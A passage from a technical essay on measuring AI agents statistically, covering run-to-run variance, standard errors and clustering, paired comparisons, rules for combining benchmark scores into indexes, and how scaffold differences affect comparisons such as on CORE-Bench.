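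When runs earn partial credit, a pass^3 ranking also depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets the mark at 0.75 and reports that the order barely changes at 0.70 or 0.80. At 0.90, the Kendall correlation with the original ranking drops to 0.74, which means that about one pair of agents in eight has swapped order, if there are no ties.

### How much a score changes from run to run

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation directly in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran all twelve combinations of three coding models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings ten times each on the 500 scenarios of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

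An agent's best and worst scores across ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% in one scaffold. Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce this variation, and the same agent then scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Inference software still introduces tiny numerical differences at that setting, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. The setting did change how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold.

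Announcements of new agents often report improvements of two or three points, which can't be distinguished from luck with a single pass through the benchmark. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that it takes about nine passes to detect a two-point gain and about 36 to detect a one-point gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of passes needed, and on a benchmark with 500 scenarios, 36 passes come to 18,000 runs for each agent.

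Repeating runs averages out only the random differences between runs made in the same way. Microsoft's article gives Claude Opus 4.6 a success rate of 37.9% on ThinkingBox, while the later paper gives 32.1%. Both figures come from 20 runs of each of 507 scenarios, enough that chance would rarely move a score by even one percentage point. The scenarios or the set-up have probably changed.

### Why more runs cannot replace more scenarios

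A benchmark's score also depends on which scenarios its developers happened to include. Miller treats the scenarios as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar ones, and asks how far the measured score is likely to be from the agent's average over the whole pool. The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For N scenarios with r runs each, it is:

standard error = √[(V + W/r) / N]

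V is the variance of the agent's success chances across scenarios. W is the average across scenarios of the variance between runs of the same scenario. For a scenario with success chance p, that variance is p(1 − p). More runs reduce only the part that contains W.

For agent X, V is 0.09. W is 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7. Agent Y has a V of zero, because all scenarios are equally hard for it, and a W of 0.24. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

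| Runs per scenario | X, 50 scenarios | Y, 50 scenarios | X, 200 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Unlimited | 4.2 | 0 | 2.1 |

With only 50 scenarios, repeating runs cannot bring agent X's standard error below 4.2 points, because another 50 scenarios might include more or fewer hard ones. A team that has the budget for 200 runs and only wants X's success rate would therefore do better to run 200 scenarios once each, for a standard error of 3.5 points, than 50 scenarios four times each, for 5.0. But the team would learn nothing about pass^k from one run per scenario. Benchmark designers have to divide their budget between measuring the success rate and measuring pass^k, and writing a good new scenario usually costs far more than rerunning an old one.

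Some readers may care only about the scenarios in the benchmark itself, for instance to check whether a scaffold change helped on those 50. V then drops out of the standard error, and five runs per scenario bring X's standard error down to 2.4 points. The repetition counts from Bjarnason and colleagues also seem to apply to this narrower question, since they are based on the variation between passes through the same 500 scenarios.

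A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. For o4-mini's 56% on the airline board, it runs from roughly 42% to 70%. DeepSeek V3, in ninth place with the same scaffold, scored 44%, which is within that interval.

This simple interval works poorly for small samples and for scores near 0% or 100%. If an agent passes every scenario, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though uncertainty remains. Better formulas exist for such cases, including the Wilson interval, which Li and colleagues used when they audited their simulated user. Two people each checked 60 messages that AI judges had labeled consistent with the scenario's facts, and both agreed with all 60 labels. The Wilson interval for that result is 94% to 100%.

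### Related scenarios

The formula assumes that scenario results are independent, but they often aren't. If five scenarios depend on the same refund rule, an agent that misreads the rule may fail all five. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and a standard correction adds a term to the formula for how much results within a cluster rise and fall together.

The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 when he accounted for questions sharing a passage. On a mathematics test with the same 250 questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On a third test, whose questions are also grouped by passage, it rose by only a tenth.

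Agent benchmarks contain many clusters of related scenarios. CAR-bench creates its impossible and ambiguous requests by altering ordinary ones, so a single journey to Paris can appear in several versions. The ThinkingBox scenarios fall into five groups, each with its own company policy, tools and records. Li and colleagues report a standard error of 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5's success rate, which treats the 507 scenarios as independent. But Opus 5 scored 81% at the retailer and 50% at the hotel company. Treating the five companies as a sample of all the companies that might use the agent gives a standard error of about 5 points, calculated from the five companies' averages. The smaller standard error applies to new requests at these five companies, while the larger one is more relevant to another company considering the agent.

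Repeated runs of the same scenario form a cluster too. A common mistake is to treat five runs of each of 50 scenarios as 250 independent results. For agent X, that mistake would give a standard error of 3.1 points instead of the correct 4.9.

### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

To judge whether one agent is better than another, a reader needs the margin of error on the difference between their scores. For two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On the airline board, the scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differ by 12 points, with a standard error of about 10 points.

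But both agents attempted the same 50 scenarios, and some scenarios are hard for nearly all agents. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two agents' results scenario by scenario and calculating the standard error of those differences. This standard error is smaller the more the agents tend to do well and badly on the same scenarios. If the two agents' scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them this way halves the variance of the difference without requiring more runs.

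For pass-or-fail results, McNemar's test serves the same purpose by counting only the scenarios on which the agents differ. o4-mini passed 28 scenarios and DeepSeek V3 passed 22. If o4-mini passed all of DeepSeek's 22 and six more, the agents differed on six scenarios. If they were equally good, each of those six would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split of six to nil in either direction would occur only 3% of the time. If o4-mini instead passed 16 scenarios that DeepSeek failed, and DeepSeek passed 10 that o4-mini failed, the totals would still be 28 and 22, but equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 33% of the time.

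Readers can't use success rates alone to tell these cases apart, so a leaderboard needs to publish results for each scenario. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies the same test to repeated runs. It marks each scenario that the agent solved in every run, then compares two settings by counting how many scenarios gained that mark and how many lost it.

Numbered ranks imply differences that the data often can't support. With 50 scenarios and one run each, only 51 scores are possible, and the airline board has 26 rows. It ranks o4-mini first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second, although both passed 28 scenarios. Agents with slightly different scores can also be tied for practical purposes, as Li and colleagues say of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, whose success rates on ThinkingBox are 1.1 points apart with standard errors of 1.9 and 1.6. The two are far from tied in the number of scenarios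 they passed all 20 times, 241 against 128.

On CAR-bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each have a standard error of about 3.2 points on pass^3 if the scenarios are treated as unrelated. The difference between first and second place is 4 points, with a standard error of about 4.6 when the two agents' results aren't paired by scenario. These results don't establish which agent is more consistent.

### Why the top score is usually too high

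Suppose 26 agents were equally good and each had a 50% chance of passing any of 50 scenarios. If each agent ran every scenario once, the best score would be about 64% on average, purely by chance. The agent at the top of a long leaderboard is likewise there partly by luck, and would probably score lower if tested again.

The runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected show the same effect with real agents. If ten teams had each submitted one of the ten Qwen3-32B runs, the top team would have beaten the bottom team by five points and scored 2.5 points above the agent's average, even though all ten teams used exactly the same software.

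The effect is weaker when agents really differ in ability, because the leader is then more likely to be the best agent. It is strongest when there are many entries, few scenarios and close scores, as there are near the top of many leaderboards. The simplest remedy is to run the leading agents again and publish only the new results. Combining the new runs with the old ones would keep some of the luck that put those agents at the top. A leaderboard could also replace each rank with a range, such as "between first and ninth".

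### How many benchmarks report their uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, and narrowed them down with keywords, an AI filter and 29 expert reviewers.

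The review covers all kinds of language-model tests, and most of the papers it examined appeared before the current agent leaderboards, so the figure for today's agents may differ. The reviewers also had to make judgments, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement across all the questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

They also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose even some of their items at random from a defined set. The others relied entirely on methods such as picking items to fit certain criteria or reusing whatever data was easy to get. A standard error accounts only for the chance variation in random sampling. If the developers of an airline benchmark sought out tricky cases, the agent's success rate on ordinary calls could lie well outside the published interval, however many scenarios they wrote.

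The calculations are easy. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that produces clustered and paired margins of error using decades-old statistical methods. The library needs a table with a result for every item, which many leaderboards don't publish.

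## Combining different scenarios into one score

The 50 scenarios on the airline board are all the same kind of job, so averaging them is uncontroversial. But most agents do several kinds of work, so someone has to decide how much each kind counts. That decision can reverse a ranking even when everyone accepts the results for each scenario.

Suppose an online shop tests two customer-service agents on 100 shopping scenarios, 20 refund scenarios and 10 security scenarios in which someone tries to get into another customer's account.

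| Agent | Shopping (100) | Refunds (20) | Security (10) | Average over scenarios | Average over categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 30% | 77.7% | 53.3% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 60% | 69.2% | 66.7% |

Agent A scores higher than agent B if the shop averages over scenarios, but lower if it averages over categories. If the shop requires at least 50% in every category, it can't use A.

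### Pooled averages and category averages

A pooled average ignores the categories and divides all successes by all scenarios. If category c has n_c scenarios and the agent's success rate there is s_c:

pooled average = Σ n_c s_c / Σ n_c

Agent A passes 90 + 8 + 3 = 101 of the 130 scenarios, and B passes 70 + 14 + 6 = 90. A category average gives each of the K categories the same weight, however many scenarios it contains:

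category average = (1/K) Σ s_c

The two rules differ only in how they weight the categories. Pooling gives shopping 77% of the weight, while category averaging gives it 33%. A is 20 points ahead on shopping and 30 points behind on each of the other two categories, so A leads whenever shopping has more than 60% of the weight.

Pooling gives more weight to categories with more scenarios, and the number of scenarios may only reflect how easy they were to write. Artificial Analysis pools the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line. Of these, 19 are from the life sciences and 8 are from the earth sciences, so the life sciences count more than twice as much.

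CAR-bench, the voice-assistant test, averages its category scores, so each of its original 50 ambiguous requests counted as much as two of its 100 ordinary ones. This rule keeps large categories from outweighing small ones, but the result depends on how the developers divide scenarios into categories. If the shop split shopping into searching, ordering and delivery, and each agent's score was the same across all three, A and B would tie at 68%, and with four such categories A would lead.

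Category averages are also noisier. One security scenario moves the category average by 3.3 points but the pooled average by 0.8. If each agent runs every scenario once and the scenarios are unrelated, A's standard error is 3.1 points for the pooled average and 6.1 for the category average. Neither A's lead under pooling nor B's lead under category averaging reaches two standard errors, unless comparing the agents scenario by scenario reduces the error.

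### Weighted indexes

Instead of leaving the weights to the scenario counts or the category boundaries, a publisher can choose them directly:

index = Σ w_c s_c, where the weights w_c add up to 1

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from November 2026, gives each of its four categories 25% of the total score and divides that share among the category's two or three tests.

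| Category | Test | Subject | Scenarios or questions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% |
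| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line work | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult exam questions | 1,000 | 10% |

A single CritPt problem therefore counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions or about 33 AutomationBench workflows. There may be good reasons for this, but they rest on judgment rather than a formula. Artificial Analysis has also changed the weights. In June 2026, it raised the share for agent tasks to 34% and cut general ability to 18%, and by October the four categories were equal again. Because the firm publishes its weights, readers can at least recalculate the index with their own.

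A test's published weight can also differ from its real influence on the ranking. If agents score between 20% and 70% on one of two equally weighted tests and between 88% and 92% on the other, the first will determine most of the order because its scores are more spread out. A publisher that changes how it converts results into a 0-to-100 score can change that spread, and so the test's influence, without changing its official weight.

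### Mean win rate

Publishers can avoid comparing points on different tests by using only the order of the agents. An agent's mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins, averaged over the categories. With m agents and K categories, and ignoring ties:

mean win rate of agent i = (number of categories and opponents where i scores higher) / [K × (m − 1)]

HELM, a set of leaderboards for language models from Stanford University, made this rule well known. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) analyses HELM as a leading example. Zhang and Hardt divide by m instead of m − 1, which lowers every figure in the same proportion and does not change the ranking.

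If the shop lists only A and B, B wins two of the three categories and leads 0.67 to 0.33. Two more agents then join the list.

| Agent | Shopping | Refunds | Security | Win rate, A and B only | Win rate, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 30% | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 80% | 30% | 20% | – | 0.44 |
| D | 75% | 25% | 15% | – | 0.11 |

A now leads, although neither A's results nor B's have changed. A beats both new agents in every category, which gives it six more wins. B beats them on refunds and security but loses to both on shopping. Adding only C would have left A and B tied at 0.67. A's developer could exploit this rule to overtake B by submitting two weaker versions of the same agent.

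HELM's newer leaderboards report a mean score instead of a mean win rate. For Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), the team also limited each subset of the tests to 1,000 randomly chosen questions to reduce imbalances in size. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on 1 June 2026, volunteers keep the leaderboards available but add no new evaluations. MTEB, a leaderboard for models that convert text into numbers for searching, uses the Borda count, which awards points according to rank. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Arrow* that the Borda count always produces the same order as the mean win rate.

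### What Arrow's theorem proves

The change at the top of the shop's leaderboard is an instance of a problem from voting theory. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with at least three candidates and at least two voters, no rule for combining the voters' rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of rankings and always returns a complete ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
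- If every voter ranks X above Y, the result does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on where the voters place anyone else.

If a leaderboard is treated as an election, the agents are the candidates and the categories are the voters. Mean win rate violates what voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding or removing one agent can change the order of two others. Zhang and Hardt prove a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for benchmarks that have at least three tasks and use only each task's ranking of the models.

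Zhang and Hardt acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover averages of scores. The category averages for A and B stay at 53.3% and 66.7% no matter which other agents join the leaderboard. This stability depends on treating a point on shopping as equal to a point on security, or whatever ratio the weights set, and that assumption needs its own justification.

The theorem also doesn't show how often problems arise in practice. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in HELM's results for 57 academic subjects, averaging each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and output length. In 44 subjects, adding one model could change the order of the others. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already listed, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

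They also tried comparing each pair of models by majority vote among the metrics. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, so the votes produced no ranking. They searched over sets of three metrics and found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

But a real leaderboard only has to handle the combinations of rankings that occur, whereas Arrow's first condition requires a rule to handle every conceivable one. Gordienko and colleagues identify patterns under which majority voting always works. In one of them, the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model first and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. HELM's rankings fitted this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics tested. The rankings of agents A to D fit it too. B beats each of the others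 in two of the three categories, while A beats C and D, and C beats D, in all three. Majority voting therefore ranks them B, A, C, D, and removing C or D doesn't change the order of the others. Maintainers can run the same check on their own results before choosing a rule.

### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt's better-known finding is empirical. The more a benchmark's model rankings differ from task to task, the more easily changes that should be irrelevant can disturb the overall ranking. They tested seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. For the second group, they searched by computer for the set of lower-ranked models whose addition would most disturb the order of the top fifth. The correlation between the differences across tasks and the disturbance to the ranking was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win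 rates, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The evidence on win rates is weaker than the count of eleven suggests, because ten of those benchmarks come from two related Stanford projects.

For benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as reducing the task's weight. Their result therefore shows that when tasks rank the models differently, the overall ranking depends heavily on each task's weight. On the shop's leaderboard, A and B likewise swap places at 60%.

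The measured disturbances are worst cases, because a computer again chose the most damaging changes and could make 99% or more of a task's answers random. But even when at least half of the answers in every task had to stay intact, the changes could move a model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the length of the table. Making the tasks more alike would not simply avoid the trade-off, because a benchmark of near-identical tasks measures only one thing.

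### Multiplying by penalties

In an average, good results can make up for bad ones. The CARLA leaderboard for simulated driving limits this by multiplying. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the driving score on a route as the percentage of the route completed, R, times an infraction factor, P:

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j)

Here n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and c_j is its coefficient:

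| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

An agent scores 50 if it finishes the route but hits one pedestrian, if it drives half the route perfectly and then stops, or if it finishes but runs four stop signs. The coefficients that make these outcomes equal are value judgments, like the weights in an index.

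Until March 2025, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light in version 1.0. Entrants found that they could score higher by stopping early. Under the old rule, an agent that runs ten red lights, evenly spaced along a route, would score 100 × 0.7¹⁰ = 2.8 for finishing, but 30 × 0.7³ = 10.3 for stopping after 30% of the route and three red lights. Under the new rule, it scores 20 for finishing and 13.6 for stopping.

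The CARLA team expects the change to make early stopping useless. That is right if infractions come at a steady rate, because the score under the new formula then always rises with distance. But an agent can still score higher by stopping just before a particular hazard. An agent that has driven 95% of a route without an infraction scores 95 if it stops there, but 50 if it drives on and hits a pedestrian. The change also raised scores in general, so the team advises against comparing results from versions 2.0 and 2.1.

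The multiplication applies only within a route. The leaderboard then takes an ordinary average over all routes, so an agent that hits a pedestrian on one route in ten and drives the other nine perfectly scores 95.

### Pairwise ratings

Some work has no fixed pass mark. Two agents might both produce a usable market analysis, with one clearly better than the other. Graders can then compare the two directly, and a statistical model can turn many such comparisons into ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the chance that agent i beats agent j depends on the difference between their ratings R:

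chance that i beats j = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A lead of 400 points means that i should win ten times for every loss, or about 91% of the time.

Artificial Analysis rates agents this way on AA-Briefcase, its test of long business projects. AI judges compare two agents' work on depth of analysis and presentation. The firm also converts results from a pass-or-fail rubric into artificial matches for the same rating. Since September 2026, it has used a variant called Crowd-BT, which allows for imperfect judges. In Crowd-BT's standard form, if agent i's work is better than agent j's with probability p, and a judge identifies the better work with probability q, then the judge prefers i's work with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When q is close to one half, the judge's verdicts provide little information about which work is better.

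To fit the rating into the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The firm fixes the rating of GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning at 1,000, which becomes 25%. Because the test has an official weight of 15%, every extra 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the test's influence on the ranking without changing its official weight.

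A rating shows only how an agent compares with others. Even if every agent's market analysis is useless, one agent will still have the highest rating. Adding agents can also shift the existing ratings slightly, because the rating method estimates them all together. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model. Raschka notes in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published rating can keep changing afterwards, so a model's visible results may no longer add up exactly to its official total.

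### Fitted scales

Averages and win rates work best when every agent has taken the same tests. Over several years that is impossible, because old tests become too easy and new ones replace them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

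expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the benchmark's curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Some models have scores on several of the 41 benchmarks, which links the benchmarks together and lets Epoch AI compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses an arbitrary scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 with medium reasoning at 150. GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of practice questions for a school mathematics competition but only 19% on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics.

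A fitted scale adds little when all the models have been tested on the same questions. Stanford CRFM compared average scores with estimates from the Rasch model, a simpler version of Epoch's curve in which every question has the same steepness. On a dataset of online comments, the two methods ranked the models identically. A more flexible curve can produce a different ranking from the average, but the main advantage of fitted scales is that they can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks.

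The method's main weakness is that it assumes a single quantity explains every score. If one model is good at mathematics and another at using tools, the method still has to rank one above the other. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) drops this assumption and finds four separate scales: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The best models had passed every human group in the analysis on scientific knowledge, but in the summer of 2026 they were only reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic capabilities. The positions of the human groups are uncertain because four of the ten attempts to fit the statistical model produced a somewhat different answer.

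METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. If t is that time and h is the agent's horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

At t = h, the agent should succeed half the time. The value of b shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Unlike an ECI value, a horizon has an easily understood unit and doesn't depend on which other agents METR has tested. However, it assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents, which is less true of some kinds of work than others.

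METR's headline figure is based on a 50% chance of success, a success rate few businesses would accept. With b = 1, an agent with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of one hour at 80% and under two and a half minutes at 99%. METR also publishes the 80% horizon, but estimates for much higher success rates would depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

To limit the influence of large groups of similar tasks, METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its group's size, a compromise between pooling and category averaging. On the shop's scenarios, this would give shopping 57% of the weight, just below the 60% at which A and B tie, so B would lead A by 68.2% to 66.6%.

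### Missing results

A leaderboard needs a rule for ranking or excluding agents that have no result in some category. If the shop averaged only the available results, A's developer could raise A's category average from 53.3% to 65% by skipping the security scenarios. Skipping refunds as well would raise it to 90%. Counting missing categories as zero removes the incentive to skip them, but it gives an agent that was never tested on security the same security score as one that failed every time.

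*AstaBench* (Ai2, 2025), a suite of 11 benchmarks for scientific research agents, gives an overall score only to agents that can attempt all four of its categories. Of the 57 agents tested, 18 qualified. None of the commercial research agents from outside Ai2 did, although several were very good at working with scientific literature. One of them, Elicit, scored about 85% or higher on a test of answering scientific questions but has no overall rank. The top-ranked agent, built by Ai2, scored 53.0% overall. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a scientist who only needs help with the literature.

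How to score a missing result depends on why it is missing. Artificial Analysis grades models that can't read images on all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, including the 272 that come with an image. That is fair if the index is meant to measure everything a model can do, but the score is then a poor measure of how well the model reasons about text. For technical failures, the firm retries up to 30 times and withholds results affected by persistent faults.

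Fitted scales such as the ECI can handle missing results because they account for how hard each completed test was, so an agent doesn't score higher just for taking easier tests. But the estimate will still be too high if developers publish only the results from tests that suit their agent.

### Tests that every agent passes

Adding a test on which every agent scores near 100% mostly just narrows the gaps between their averages. Suppose the shop adds a category for looking up orders, on which A scores 99% and B scores 98%. B's lead in the category average shrinks from 13.3 points to under 10, although nothing important has changed. The distortion is worse with mean win rate. If only A and B are listed, A wins a second category by one point, and the two agents tie at 0.50.

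Publishers usually respond by removing the easy material. In version 4.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that leading models had largely mastered, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. It has since removed 30 of CritPt's 70 problems because seven leading models solved them in all five attempts. A model that solves 56 of the 70, including those 30, scores 80% on the full set but 65% on the remaining 40.

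This restores the differences between leading models but breaks continuity. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a related choice for designers. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally difficult can detect small differences between agents near that level but provides little information about other agents. Varying the difficulty widely covers more agents but measures each of them less precisely.

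Easy scenarios can also show when an update has made an agent less reliable, which rankings don't capture. A shop would want to know if an update cut its agent's success rate on order look-ups from 99% to 95%, because the agent would fail five times as often on what may be its most common request. A developer can leave such scenarios out of the ranking and run them as a separate check.

### Strengths that hide dangerous failures

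A's pooled average of 77.7% includes seven failures in ten security scenarios. If those failures let strangers into customers' accounts, no number of successful shopping sessions makes up for them. Adjusting the weights only changes how many shopping successes offset a security failure, so some publishers use rules that prevent shopping successes from offsetting security failures at all.

On AutomationBench-AA, an agent's score for each workflow is the percentage of objectives it completes, but the score drops to zero if the agent breaks any of the workflow's guardrails. FrontierCode 2.0 similarly gives zero to a code change that fails any check its graders consider essential. The penalty again applies only within one scenario, so an agent that broke a guardrail in 5% of workflows and completed the rest perfectly would score 95% on AutomationBench-AA.

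A minimum score for each category, like the shop's 50% rule, works across scenarios if there are enough of them to make it fair. With only ten security scenarios, an agent that would succeed on 60% of all such scenarios has a one-in-six chance of scoring below 50%, and an agent that would succeed on 40% has a 37% chance of passing. A cut-off also treats 49% and 50% as completely different, so it should come with a margin of error. Another approach is to report safety separately, as HAL does, and leave it out of the overall reliability score.

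### One number or a profile

The practical argument for a single score is that a buyer choosing one agent from a table of nine results has to combine them somehow, and an explicit formula is easier to examine than a private impression. A single score also lets people track progress over years, which is the purpose of the ECI.

A single overall score also makes selective reporting harder. If five equally good agents took nine unrelated tests, each agent would have an 87% chance of coming first on at least one, and its developer could build an announcement around that result. A fixed overall score prevents this if the publisher sets the formula before seeing the results.

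Agents that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) finds that one underlying factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation in scores across many agent benchmarks, so an overall score loses less information than the variety of tests suggests. But the study had results for only 16 systems. The same kind of factor also accounts for only 32.0% of the variation between individual tasks, so an overall score is a much weaker guide to how well an agent will do on a particular task.

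Real models can score very unevenly across categories. Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 on the Intelligence Index, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26.0 in all four categories would get the same index score.

Publishers can also offer different totals for different users. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. Each weights abilities by how often they appear in that field's real tasks. The finance index, for example, gives 30% of the weight to multi-step knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. Weighting by frequency also matters for estimating how often an agent will fail in use.

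The strongest reason to publish the profile alongside the total is that it can help readers make a better decision than picking the winner. If the shop sent shopping requests to A and everything else to B, the pair would pass 110 of the 130 scenarios, or 84.6%. That beats either agent alone under both kinds of average. Ai2's top-ranked agent already works this way, routing each problem to one of five specialised helpers.

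## Whether two rows can be compared

On Princeton University's airline board, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet share the top score of 56%, but the two rows differ in more than the model. o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort in a scaffold written for τ-bench, while Claude ran without extra reasoning in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. Other pairs of rows may differ in their step and cost limits, the computer the agent works on, the model that plays the customer, or the version of the scenarios and grading code.

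Scores for the same model can differ even more when they come from different publishers. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables that AI companies published with their new models in September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for its own Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Anthropic reported 75.4% and Meta 68.3%. Marie attributes such gaps to some mix of differences in benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budgets and scoring.

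### The CORE-Bench case

HAL was designed to run many models in the same scaffold, so that readers could compare the models directly. On CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code behind published papers, that scaffold was CORE-Agent. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted runs that used Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The HAL team reported the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

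| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 comes first in one scaffold and last in the other. Each score comes from a single run of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 is too large to be luck. The scaffold may not be the only difference, because HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page lists the two Sonnet scores for CORE-Agent at high reasoning effort but gives no effort setting for the Claude Code rows.

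Carlini also found grading errors. The grader accepted any answer within a range calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code. When those runs gave identical results, the range shrank to a single number, and the grader failed answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had more than one valid reading. The HAL team marked eight of Opus 4.5's answers correct by hand and removed another task because its dataset was no longer online. This raised the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 78% to 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The other rows still show their automatic grades, so the fair comparison for Opus 4.5 is 78% against 42%.

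That gap shrank on a corrected version of the benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) fixed or removed tasks with errors or shortcuts and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a difference of three tasks. Because both the tasks and the grading had changed, these results can't show why the gap shrank.

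Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent, the only perfect score on these 39 tasks, so the scaffold wasn't simply out of date. GPT-5.4 scored 51% in CORE-Agent and 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. Judging by the logs, it may have done worse in CORE-Agent because it got 56% of its answers there by having a vision model read a chart, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Across the agents, reading a chart usually worked after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the code.

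Scaffolds with equal scores may also solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but 12 of the 39 tasks were solved in only one of the two. Some of those 12 results would probably also have differed between two runs of the same scaffold.

### Changing the scaffold or just running it again

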